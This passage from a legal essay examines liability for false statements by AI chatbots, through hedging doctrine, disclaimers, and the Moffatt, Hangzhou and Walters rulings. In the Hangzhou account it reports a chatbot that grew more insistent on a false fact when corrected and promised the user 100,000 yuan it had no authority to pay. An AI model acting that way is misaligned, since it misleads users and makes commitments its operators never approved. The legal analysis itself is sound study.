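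Esso also argued that only people in the business of giving advice owe a duty of care for it, as the majority had held in the Australian appeal of 1970. Lord Justice Ormrod preferred the dissent, because he thought the majority's limit would leave almost nothing of *Hedley Byrne*. His view matters for businesses such as shops and airlines, which offer chatbots to customers but do not sell advice.

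### What "we believe" implies

The fullest judicial discussion of hedged statements is in a securities case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing home residents, sold shares to the public. In the required registration statement, it wrote, "We believe our contract arrangements ... are in compliance with applicable federal and state laws." The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken illegal payments from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares also sued.

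The investors sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which applies when a registration statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits a material fact needed to keep its statements from being misleading. Section 11 does not require investors to prove fraud or carelessness.

Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, began with untrue statements. "The coffee is hot" expresses certainty and "I think the coffee is hot" does not, so someone who sincerely says the latter has not misstated a fact if the coffee is cold. An opinion can still contain a false statement of fact if the speaker does not hold the opinion or if the sentence includes a false supporting fact. Kagan gave the example of a chief executive who says she believes her company's TVs are the sharpest on the market because they use a patented technology that rivals lack. If the company has no such technology,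 she has misstated a fact even though she said "I believe." Similarly, a chatbot that answers "I think it's one month, because the state housing code sets that period" has made an unhedged claim about the code.

The pension funds did not dispute that Omnicare sincerely believed it was obeying the law, so they could not win on this point, but they could still argue that Omnicare had left something out. Kagan rejected Omnicare's reply that a sincere opinion tells people only what the speaker thinks and so can never mislead them about anything else. She reasoned that an investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" in a formal document will expect the company to have made some meaningful legal inquiry. If the company consulted no lawyer, or knew that the government took the opposite view, the sentence could mislead the investor even though the company believed it.

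The majority did not require companies to disclose every doubt, because readers know that people often reach opinions by weighing conflicting evidence. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer questions it, the company can say "we believe" without mentioning the junior lawyer, even if he later proves to be right. Kagan also wrote that a reasonable person would assume more investigation behind an exact figure, as in "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse", than behind "I believe we have enough supply on hand to meet demand".

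Precise answers from a chatbot can mislead its users. A language model can produce "30 days under section 14(b)" as easily as "about a month", whether or not it has looked anything up. People who cite a subsection have usually read it, so a user may wrongly assume that the chatbot has too, and adding "I think" would not correct that mistake.

A hedge can therefore convey how likely an answer is to be right or what it is based on, and equally confident answers can have different bases. Suppose a chatbot is 80% confident in "one month" because that is the usual period in most places. It might be equally confident after reading the local statute and finding one clause ambiguous. "I'm about 80% sure" would be well calibrated in both cases, but only in the first could the tenant remove most of the doubt by spending two minutes on an official website. The chatbot could let her know this by saying,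 "One month is common, but I haven't checked the rule where you live." On the majority's reasoning, a company can avoid misleading readers by disclosing the basis of its opinion or by making clear how tentative the opinion is.

The court did not decide whether Omnicare had misled anyone. The funds alleged that Omnicare had failed to disclose a warning from one of its lawyers that a particular contract carried "a heightened risk" of breaking the law. The majority sent the case back for the lower courts to consider whether the complaint properly alleged this omission and, if so, how much the warning mattered, given the lawyer's standing and the other advice Omnicare had. The lower courts also had to read Omnicare's opinion alongside its caveats, including its disclosure that the government had "significant concerns" about some of the payments.

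### Justice Scalia's objection

Justice Scalia agreed that a sincere opinion is not an untrue fact, but thought the majority read far too much into "we believe". He argued that someone who relies on an expert also relies on the expert's judgment of how much investigation the question needs. In his view, the opinion implies only that the expert considered his basis sufficient, not that the listener or a judge would. He also asked whether speakers would have to say "in my highly tentative estimation" if "in my estimation" did not make their hesitation clear enough for the majority.

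His question about wording is a good one for chatbots. If developers add "I think" to every answer, users will stop hearing any doubt in it, and the chatbot will need stronger words to express real doubt. His argument about the expert's own standard carries less weight in negligence, where a claimant can rely directly on the objective standard of care. He accepted that a lawyer whose investigation is objectively unreasonable may be liable for malpractice, even if the lawyer considers it adequate. The disagreement was about whether that lawyer has also misrepresented something.

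*Omnicare* is a limited guide to chatbots because Section 11 is a strict statute for formal documents that lawyers draft with care. Kagan contrasted these documents with the off-the-cuff judgments people share in daily life. A chat window looks informal, but the answers in it often read like a prepared memo. *Omnicare* is still relevant to hedging because the U.S. Supreme Court drew on the common law of misrepresentation to explain how a reasonable person understands an opinion. The Court cited the same 1884 passage that Lord Justice Shaw had used against Esso.

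Scalia thought that the common law in 1933 was narrower, allowing a claim for a negligent opinion only when a professional gave it on facts that both sides knew equally well, typically a lawyer advising on facts the client had described. The tenant's exchange is fairly close to that example, because she describes her tenancy and the chatbot tells her what the law requires. Even under that rule, then, the harder question would be whether a chatbot's answer counts as a professional opinion.

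### Half-truths and silence

People negotiating at arm's length usually have no duty to volunteer information, but once they speak, they must not mislead by leaving out part of the truth. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a securities case, Justice Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Not telling his parents is a pure omission, but telling them he had dessert is a half-truth.

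Section 551 of the Restatement, which covers business transactions, sets out several exceptions to the freedom to stay silent. A party who makes a partial statement must add whatever is needed to keep it from misleading, and a party who learns that an earlier statement was untrue, or has become untrue, must correct it. A relationship of trust can also create a duty to disclose, which is one reason a client can expect more disclosure from her own lawyer than from the other party in a negotiation.

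Suppose the tenant's local law requires one month's notice for tenancies of under a year and two months' for longer ones. She tells the chatbot that she has lived in her flat for three years, and it replies, "Tenants on short tenancies must give one month's notice." The sentence is true, but it misleads her because it omits the part of the law that applies to her. If the chatbot gives the right period but doesn't mention that she should photograph the flat before leaving, it omits useful advice without misleading her. The rule on half-truths covers only the first omission. A duty to mention the photographs would need some other source, such as a promise to guide her through the whole move.

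When sources conflict, a fair hedge would reflect their quality as well as their number. In the *Omnicare* example, the junior lawyer's doubt could go unmentioned because his colleagues were more senior as well as more numerous. A chatbot that leaves out a housing authority page saying two months because six blogs say one is more like a company that doesn't mention that it knows the government disagrees with it.

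### Disclaimers between businesses and to consumers

The bank's letter in *Hedley Byrne* contained both a hedge and a disclaimer. According to the case summary *Hedley Byrne Heller*, the bank described its client as "considered good for its ordinary business engagements" under the heading "without responsibility on the part of this bank". The word "considered" presents the assessment as an opinion, and "ordinary" limits what it covers. The disclaimer in the heading gave the advertising agency no information about whether the client could pay.

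The heading nevertheless decided the case. The trial judge had said that, if the bank owed a duty, he would have found it negligent without hesitation. The House of Lords did not consider whether the bank had been careless because, as *Liability in Negligence for Statement* recounts, all the judges relied on the disclaimer to hold that no duty arose. The result is easy to defend between two businesses. The agency had paid the bank nothing, and could have asked its client for payment in advance if it did not want to rely on a reference for which the bank refused responsibility.

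Mrs Smith's valuation in *Smith v Eric S Bush* carried a disclaimer in red lettering and, in Lord Griffiths' words, "in the clearest terms". He accepted that it would have protected the surveyors at common law. But under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business could not exclude liability for negligence that caused death or personal injury, and could exclude it for other losses only if doing so was reasonable.

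The judges decided her case together with that of Mr and Mrs Harris, two young first-time buyers. Their local council had its own employee value a house they wanted to buy. On the form they signed, the council denied all responsibility for the valuation and advised them to hire a surveyor. They paid £9,000 for the house. Three years later, one builder quoted £13,000 to make it safe, and another refused the job as impractical and unsafe. The Court of Appeal had found for the council, reasoning that the notice prevented any duty from arising and so left no liability for the Act to control. The House of Lords rejected this because any business could then escape the Act by denying that it owed a duty of care. A judge must first ask whether there would have been a duty without the notice, and then whether it is fair to let the speaker rely on it.

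The speaker has to prove that it is. As the Estates Gazette reports, Lord Griffiths listed four matters that a judge should always consider:

- whether the two sides had equal bargaining power;
- whether the listener could reasonably have obtained the advice elsewhere, given the cost and time;
- how difficult the task was; and
- what the practical consequences would be, including the sums at stake and who could insure against the loss.

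Four factors counted against the surveyors' disclaimer. Mrs Smith could not negotiate, she would have had to pay again for a second survey, looking for visible defects was elementary work for a surveyor, and the surveyors could insure against a loss that might have ruined her. Lord Griffiths would have been more willing to uphold a disclaimer where "breathtaking sums" depended on advice that nobody could fully insure.

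The tenant's case is less clear. In her favor, she cannot negotiate over the disclaimer under the chat window, the company can easily find a standard notice period, and it can spread small losses over many users. But if she paid nothing and an official web page would have answered her question, the company has an argument that the surveyors lacked. That argument is weaker if only a lawyer could answer the question, unless the question is so difficult that any answer is risky. A UK judge would now apply the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which replaced the 1977 Act for notices to consumers and requires them to be fair.

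### Specific warnings and boilerplate

American judges have developed a doctrine, known as "bespeaks caution", that separates useful warnings from routine ones. It protects a company whose forecast or opinion comes with warnings specific enough to change how a reasonable investor would read it.

The best-known example concerns the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. In 1988 Donald Trump's companies sold $675 million of bonds to pay for it, with a prospectus stating a belief that the casino would earn enough to cover the debt. It did not, and bondholders sued. The prospectus had also warned that the casino had no operating history and would be unusually large, and that competition in Atlantic City was intense. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in 1993 because no reasonable investor could have read the forecast without those risks in mind. The judges added that a blanket warning that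 an investment is risky would not ordinarily be enough, because warnings must address the particular forecast the investor is suing over.

A warning can also be specific and still too weak. In a 1996 case about investment partnerships, Judge Milton Pollack imagined a hiker who tells his companion to walk slowly because there might be a ditch ahead, when he is nearly certain that the Grand Canyon is one foot away. The doctrine would not protect him. This comes close to a rule of calibration, because the speaker is at fault when the doubt he expresses doesn't match the danger he knows about. A chatbot that had just found the local two-month rule would make a similar understatement if it said "Some places may have different rules."

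### What a hedge changes and what a disclaimer changes

A hedge changes what the speaker asserts. If the chatbot tells the tenant "Probably one month, but some places require two", the answer is not false merely because she owed two. It can still be careless, for example if a brief search would have settled the matter or if "probably" overstates the odds. A disclaimer is meant to change who bears the loss, without changing the assertion. If the chatbot says "One month" and adds a notice that the company accepts no liability, the answer is still wrong.

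A disclaimer can be informative, because a speaker who refuses to stand behind a statement may doubt it. The agency in *Hedley Byrne* might reasonably have concluded that the bank doubted its own reference. But if every bank puts the same heading on every reference, a reader can't learn anything from the heading about a particular client.

The notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is a disclaimer, but it looks like a hedge because it describes the chatbot's reliability. Suppose the chatbot answers 95% of all questions correctly but only 60% of those about local tenancy law. The notice is accurate for both. A tenant who has found the chatbot reliable on other topics may take the notice to mean a 5% risk of error, when the risk for a tenancy question is 40%.

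A notice that readers are known to ignore may neither change what they understand nor shift the loss to them, as with the building society's warning in *Yianni*. Experiments are needed to find out whether people notice and act on hedges in chatbot answers. The cases show only why a company that knows whether they do cannot safely ignore that knowledge.

### The cost of too many warnings

The valuers' lawyer in *Smith* predicted that surveyors who could not disclaim liability would become more cautious and write gloomier reports. Lord Templeman thought that accepting such arguments would defeat the purpose of the 1977 Act, but the prediction is plausible, because a speaker who fears being sued over a missing warning and faces no penalty for an unnecessary one will tend to warn too much. Justice Marshall raised the same concern in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the source of *Omnicare*'s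 test of what is material. He feared that managers would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

Judges in product liability cases disagree about how serious this problem is. In *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), a teenager poured cologne over a lit candle to scent it, and the flames burned her friend. Maryland's highest court let the friend's claim succeed. It reasoned that a warning about a hidden danger usually costs only some extra printing on the label, so the balance will almost always favour giving one.

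In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), Judge Stephen Williams ruled against a construction worker who argued that a propane supplier's warnings were not detailed enough. The worker had been burned when propane escaped from cylinders near a heater. Williams reasoned that the main drawback of a longer label is the time and attention it takes to read, not the expense of printing it. Each added item weakens the others, and readers with short attention spans miss what matters.

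A chatbot can produce extra words with almost no effort, so nearly all of their burden falls on the reader's attention. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong and all 100 carry a warning, the tenant must check every answer to find the errors, and she will probably give up. If the chatbot warns on only 20 answers, including 8 of the wrong ones, she can find most of the errors with a fifth of the work. The other two errors carry no warning, and she may trust them more because the chatbot flagged its doubts elsewhere.

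A developer cannot use Williams's argument to justify omitting all warnings. A gas supplier has to use the same cylinder label for every worker who might handle it, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. It can mention the two-month rule to a tenant who has lived in her flat for three years and leave it out for everyone else.

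## Rulings and legal opinion on false statements by chatbots

Very few claims over a chatbot's false statement have reached a judgment. In the three best known, a passenger won a small claim against an airline in British Columbia, and AI companies defeated a user's suit in Hangzhou and a libel suit in Georgia. Lawyers' predictions of how other courts would decide such claims rest mostly on older cases about human speakers.

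### The airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that the airline offered reduced fares after a death in the family, and that passengers who had already travelled could apply for one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought separate full-price tickets for the outbound and return flights, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to a page on the airline's website that set out this policy.

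In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a single member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Christopher Rivers, applied the five Canadian requirements for negligent misrepresentation. He found in one sentence that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because they were service provider and consumer. Wong points out in *Chatbots duty of care* that he cited no authority for this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

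Rivers gave little reasoning on carelessness. Air Canada gave no evidence about what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers did not discuss how the airline had built or tested it. He inferred a lack of care from the wrong answer and from the airline's failure to explain it. This comes close to treating the answer as if the airline had guaranteed it. The inference is easier to accept for an airline's chatbot describing its own fares than for a chatbot that answers questions about everything, because the airline knows the right answers and can easily check the chatbot's replies against them.

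Air Canada's best argument was that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule. Rivers answered that nothing showed the linked page to be "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, and that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. In *Steel v NRAM*, by contrast, the lender had negotiated the agreement that the borrower's solicitor misdescribed, and had the terms in its own file. Moffatt had no such knowledge, and nothing about the link suggested that the page contradicted the answer. If the chatbot had written "I may have this rule wrong, so read this page before you book", the airline would have had a much stronger argument that it was unreasonable to rely on the answer.

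Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. He awarded $650.88 in Canadian dollars, which he calculated as the difference between the $1,630.36 Moffatt had paid and the $979.48 that two bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. Rivers added up both fares incorrectly. The prices listed in the decision come to $1,640.36 and $969.48, so Moffatt should have received another $20.

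The decision carries little authority. The tribunal handles small claims informally, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions. Moffatt had no representative, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so a better-prepared company might have had a defence that Rivers did not need to consider. Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of private lawyers a few days after the ruling.

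Few lawyers dispute the result in *Moffatt*. Hoyle, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, saw no difference between this chatbot and a page of frequently asked questions that displays a wrong answer because of a software error. He added that even if the chatbot were a separate person, the airline had given it apparent authority to answer customers. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The step may be even smaller, because Moffatt used the chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the decision does not establish that the chatbot composed its own sentences. If an employee wrote the false sentence in advance, *Moffatt* offers only indirect guidance on a model that produces a sentence nobody at the company has seen.

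### The care required in Hangzhou

The Hangzhou Internet Court heard a case about that kind of model. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about one of the university's campuses. When he objected, the chatbot repeated that the campus existed and promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's own admissions information, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, claiming 9,999 yuan.

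The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the judgment was still not public in February 2026, so accounts of the court's reasoning come from its announcement and press reports.

The promise of compensation did not bind the company. An AI system is not a person under Chinese civil law, so it could not make its own promise or act as the company's agent. The company had not used the system to convey any decision to pay, and the court thought Liang could not reasonably treat a randomly generated promise as the company's own.

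The court judged the false information under negligence rather than strict liability, according to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报. The court reasoned that a chatbot is a service without one specific purpose or a workable quality test, that its output is not usually highly dangerous in itself, and that its provider cannot foresee or control each answer well enough to justify strict liability. The judges also worried that strict liability would hold back the industry. Because Liang complained only of lost opportunities and extra costs, which are purely economic losses, he had to show that the company had breached a duty of care as well as that he had been harmed.

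The court divided that duty into three parts. The strictest concerns content that the law prohibits, which the provider must review closely. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the case, calls this a duty of result: if the system generates illegal content, the provider is at fault. For ordinary inaccuracies the provider owes only reasonable efforts, and the other two parts of the duty describe them:

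- It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong. Where an answer could affect someone's safety or property, a notice in the terms is not enough, and the provider must give a clear warning at the time.
- It must use the accuracy measures that are standard in the industry. One example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers.

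The court found that the company had taken reasonable care because it had put notices on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and because it used retrieval. Liang also failed to prove loss or causation. He had no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply, and the court thought the false answer had not materially affected his decision.

This standard is more detailed than the one in *Moffatt*, but it mainly concerns what the company did for all its users, not the conversation in question. Liang had told the chatbot that it was wrong, the kind of warning sign that obliged the valuers in *Smith v Eric S Bush* to look further, but the chatbot became more insistent. According to the published accounts, the court did not treat this as a separate failing. The industry benchmark also has a weakness, because if every provider skips an easy check, they all still reach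 what CTILS calls the average market level.

The court noted that services for healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship must meet higher technical requirements and take special precautions, but it did not have to decide what these would be.

A senior judge of the court added in a comment that the public should treat generative AI as an aid to writing and searching, not as a reliable authority, and should check its answers against other sources. Rivers took nearly the opposite view, that a customer need not double-check. The difference is partly due to the services, since an airline's customer has more reason to trust the airline about its own refunds than Liang had to trust a general chatbot about a university. But the comment is advice about how people should behave, and the judges in *Smith* gave more weight to evidence of how people actually behave.

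### Warnings in a libel case

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia trial court considered both warnings and negligence, though the claim was for defamation, which means publishing a false statement that harms someone's reputation. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely described it as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Riehl soon found that this was untrue and did not publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

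The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial on several grounds, including that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. OpenAI had given users a general warning that ChatGPT could be wrong. ChatGPT had also told Riehl, in the same conversation, that it could not open the link he had provided and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. These two statements were much closer to hedges than to disclaimers because they explained why this particular answer was doubtful. The ruling therefore gives only limited support to the view that a standard notice is enough on its own.

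Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because a prudent company would not release a system that invents false statements about people. The judge replied that this would put OpenAI at fault for operating ChatGPT at all, no matter how much care it took. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered none. OpenAI's expert described the company's work to reduce hallucinations and its repeated warnings, the same kind of evidence that satisfied the court in Hangzhou.

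The case is less relevant to the tenant. Walters was not the user, so the court did not have to decide whether a user could reasonably rely on ChatGPT, and the user who read the answer did not believe it. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and the judge held that he was a public figure, who must prove more than negligence. Negligence was one of several grounds for the result.

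Two other American cases were still undecided after July 2026. In *Starbuck v. Google*, the activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI systems falsely linked him to serious crimes. In July, a judge refused to dismiss the case, which means the allegations could support a claim if true. The ruling did not decide whether Google was careless. *Winters v. OpenAI*, filed the same month, concerns medical advice to a user. That makes it closer to the tenant's situation, but courts usually treat bodily harm under different rules from financial loss.

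### What English lawyers predict

The most detailed prediction comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group with government backing that publishes statements on how English law is likely to treat new technology. Six barristers (Lavy, Munden and colleagues) prepared its July 2026 statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, with help from a group of experts. The statement does not bind judges (Morgan, *Who pays when AI gets it wrong?*, 2026), but Mishcon de Reya expects them to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026). Whittaker, a member of the expert group, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statement on cryptoassets.

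The first difficulty is deciding whose statement a chatbot's answer is. A claim for negligent misstatement needs a statement made by a person or on a person's behalf. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), no English court has decided whether an AI system can speak on anyone's behalf. The Taskforce sees two main ways to connect an answer to a company.

The more important way to attribute a chatbot's statement to a person or business is holding out, which means presenting the chatbot to the public as speaking for the business. An airline that puts a chatbot on its help page implies that customers can treat its answers as the airline's own. The other way is adoption, where a person makes the chatbot's statement his own. If a letting agent copies the chatbot's answer into an email and signs it, he has adopted it, and it no longer matters that a machine drafted it.

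On this view, the business that deploys a chatbot is a more likely defendant than the company that developed the model. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to be "making a statement" to the chatbot's users. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, which summarises the January draft, adds that to be liable, a developer will generally need to know that people are likely to act on the information for a known purpose. The developer of a general model who doesn't know of a particular use is therefore much less exposed than one who builds a product for that use. The company need not know the individual user, and it may be enough that the chatbot serves a group such as visitors to a website.

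The Taskforce goes further for someone who merely passes on a chatbot's output. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a person who presents information as AI-generated, and has no knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. This seems right for a neighbour who forwards the tenant a chatbot's answer and says where it came from. It is much less convincing for the company that trained the chatbot, chose its sources and sells subscriptions to it, because the company, unlike the neighbour, can make future answers more accurate.

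The Taskforce leaves some room for a claim against such a company. Even if the company did not make the chatbot's statement, it may have made implied statements about the chatbot, such as how it was tested or how accurate it is. Suppose a developer advertises "reliable answers on renters' rights" after testing only questions about mortgages. The tenant could then base a claim on the advertisement, which people wrote and approved, without having to prove that the company said "one month".

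Even if a company is responsible for its chatbot's statement, a claimant must still prove carelessness. According to Slaughter and May, the Taskforce would look for carelessness in decisions about design, testing and deployment rather than in the output itself. The chatbot owes no duty that it could breach, and nobody at the company wrote the statement.

If an employee of a letting agency carelessly tells the tenant "one month", the agency is vicariously liable, meaning it is responsible for the employee's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. The Taskforce holds that vicarious liability cannot apply to a chatbot because there is no other person whose negligence the company could be responsible for. On this view, the tenant would have to identify a careless decision by the people who chose or tested the chatbot, and the evidence for that is in the company's files. Replacing a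 clerk with a chatbot could therefore make an agency harder to sue over the same false statement. A&O Shearman notes that judges can reduce this difficulty by drawing inferences against a company that failed to keep records. Rivers did something similar when Air Canada produced no evidence about its fares.

The January draft lists several factors that bear on reliance: how the company marketed the chatbot, whether its users are consumers or professionals, whether they know they are talking to a machine, and what society has come to expect of such systems. Those expectations could rise or fall. Sookman asks in National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI system that people know to be unreliable. Trusting a model becomes easier to defend as models improve and more people use them for everyday questions, and the improvement also makes the remaining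 errors harder for users to spot.

The final statement also covers the user's own carelessness, which usually reduces damages without ending the claim. Mishcon de Reya cites the Taskforce's example of someone who follows an AI system's driving route despite knowing that it leads through serious hazards. Enyo Law adds that a consumer is less likely than a business to have damages reduced for carelessness.

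The Taskforce suggests that a company that releases updates to fix known risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care for those risks. A&O Shearman acknowledges that this could discourage companies from fixing faults, but expects the incentive to fix them to be stronger, because a company that leaves a known fault alone invites more claims and will look careless if a judge finds a duty anyway.

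The law firm article *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) advises businesses to tell users that a chatbot is AI, that it may be wrong, and that its views are not those of the organisation. The last statement is hard to reconcile with using the chatbot to answer customers. After *Smith*, a business could rely on such a notice against a consumer only if it was fair.

Wong thinks that a general disclaimer should not remove the duty. He starts from two UK Supreme Court decisions of 2021, under which a defendant's duty depends on what risk it undertook to guard against. A company that markets an "intelligent assistant" arguably undertakes to provide roughly what a human secretary would. If so, it should look up a published notice period with reasonable care, but it would not be promising a lawyer's opinion on a disputed lease. In Wong's view, the company's terms do not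 settle what it undertook. Nor do the chatbot's claims about itself, since users can manipulate a chatbot into claiming almost anything.

### Speaker, knowledge and breach

*Care for Chatbots* (Wills, 2025), by a member of the Taskforce's expert group, had already addressed the difficulties more theoretically. It examines how English and Canadian negligence law would treat someone who loses money by relying on a language model, and finds obstacles at three points.

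Wills ties the identity of the speaker to control, but several parties control a chatbot in different senses. A letting agency might run a model on its own computers without knowing why it answers as it does, while the developer who trained it understands far more but never touches those computers. Wills would have judges give more weight to understanding how a system works than to owning the hardware. This points towards developers more strongly than the Taskforce's emphasis on holding out does. However, a business could then try to reduce its responsibility by remaining ignorant of the system it uses.

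Another obstacle is that the company may know nothing about the listener. The older cases assume that a speaker who responds to someone's situation knows something about it. This assumption fails for a language model, which can tailor its answer to a tenant's circumstances without anyone at the company learning of them. Wills proposes redefining knowledge so that a company can owe a duty of care when its model gives individual advice.

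The proposal has a good argument behind it, because if only human knowledge counted, a company could escape the duty by automating the conversation, even though the advice would be just as personal. The difficulty is deciding how much knowledge to attribute to the company. The tenant may have mentioned her three-year tenancy six months ago, in a conversation the system stored but did not use. A judge who treated every stored fact as known would demand far more of a chatbot than of a human adviser with an ordinary memory. A more modest rule would count only what the user said in the current exchange and anything the system retrieved to answer her.

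The third obstacle is the relation between breach and causation. Wills asks how the law should describe someone who follows an imprudent process but does something justifiable. Suppose a letting agency puts an untested chatbot on its website, and the chatbot tells the tenant "one month" because the government's website gives that wrong answer. A careful human adviser would have told her the same. Either the agency breached its duty by using an untested system but the breach did not cause her loss, or there was no breach because the advice was as good as a careful adviser's.

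The distinction matters even though the tenant loses either way. On the first description, the agency is careless every time the untested chatbot answers a question, and it avoids liability here only because this answer would have been the same with due care. On the second, using a language model is never a breach in itself, and whether there was a breach depends on the answer given.

The opposite case matters more for hallucinations. Suppose the agency tested its chatbot thoroughly, but the chatbot still told one tenant in ten thousand "one month" when every official source said two. The agency was careful if judged by its process, so the tenant would bear the loss, but its answer was worse than any competent adviser would have given. The Taskforce and the Hangzhou court judge the process, while Rivers came close to judging the answer. The choice between these two tests may matter more than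 any other in the doctrine for an AI company with a well-tested product.

### Free speech and the case for a wider duty

American lawyers also argue about whether courts should get as far as assessing the company's care in claims of this kind. Jane Bambauer takes up the question in an essay on negligent AI speech, part of which appeared on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. She concentrates on duty because it comes first. If the company owed the user no duty, the claim fails at that stage, even if the user could prove that she lost money because the company was careless.

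American courts usually do not hold people liable for giving one another careless advice. Bambauer notes that the traditional duty rules have absorbed the First Amendment's free-speech principles. The publisher in the mushroom case, for example, won because it had no duty to check the book. But Bambauer warns that these rules could fall short if courts apply them to AI without change.

A developer may object to liability on free-speech grounds by arguing that a chatbot's answers are the developer's own expression. It may also rely on the rights of listeners, who lose access to useful information if the developer stops its chatbot from answering legal and medical questions for fear of being sued. The second argument is stronger because it does not require anyone to have meant what the chatbot said. In a 2025 ruling at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies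 over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to decide that a chatbot's output is speech.

Neither part of the objection rules out every claim for negligent misrepresentation. Auditors, valuers and solicitors also provide their services through speech, and American courts have held professionals to a duty of care despite the First Amendment. The objection is most persuasive for general discussion that a chatbot would offer to anyone, and least persuasive where a company invites people to describe their circumstances and then tells them what to do.

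Another American obstacle is Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for information provided by others. Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley, in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), argue that whether it covers a model's output depends on how the system works. A chatbot that quotes a housing blog word for word is more likely to be protected than one that composes its own sentence. They oppose blanket immunity for AI but also ask judges to consider which designs their rulings would reward. If quoting carries less legal risk than composing, developers have a reason to build chatbots that copy an unreliable page instead of comparing it with a better one.

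Those who favour liability rely mainly on foreseeability. Mark MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press' *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* that when a system answers in fluent human language, people will foreseeably ask it legal, medical and mental health questions and act on the replies. He draws on product liability, which requires manufacturers to make products reasonably safe for their foreseeable uses, and concludes that a disclaimer is not a complete defence. The analogy is strongest for bodily harm, because product liability seldom covers a purely financial loss like the tenant's.

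Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would keep negligence as the main framework and extend it in two ways. Courts would recognise a duty of care for some economic and emotional injuries, where a model behaves much like a human committing a serious wrong. They would also borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a claimant use the failure itself as evidence of a defect when she cannot identify its exact cause. The second change would ease the problem of proof that the Taskforce's approach creates. But the first is too narrow to help with most everyday errors, such as misstating a notice period, because they resemble human carelessness more than a serious wrong like fraud.

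### Statutes and bills

Legislatures have done little about careless answers that cost users only money. England has no liability regime specific to AI. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but it does not compensate pure economic loss, and the Taskforce thinks it is unlikely to cover standalone software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the Act.

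The European Union proposed a directive on AI liability and then dropped it. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it too covers only harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data. China's rules on generative AI require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and the Hangzhou court read this as a duty to make an effort, not to guarantee correct answers.

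A bill introduced in New York in 2025 addressed the situation in *Moffatt*. It proposed that a business could not disclaim liability for materially misleading information from its chatbot that causes a user financial loss, even if the business told the user they were talking to a machine. Other laws rely on notices instead. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Such a notice helps the tenant only if she already knows how often the system is wrong about tenancy law.

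The tenant would have a good claim against a letting agency whose own chatbot had told her "one month", because the agency presented the chatbot as speaking for the business and could easily have checked such a basic rule. If she instead sued the developer of a general-purpose chatbot with a prominent notice, she would probably lose under the Hangzhou court's approach, and in England she would struggle to show that the developer had made the statement at all. Even with a sound legal argument, she could spend far more than $600 on expert evidence about how the developer tested its model.

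## Scholars' proposals for a standard of care in AI statements

Some scholars would judge AI statements by standards designed for AI, which could avoid much of the expense of proving that a company was careless. Others want standards for harms that negligent misrepresentation does not cover.

### Why truthfulness and not honesty

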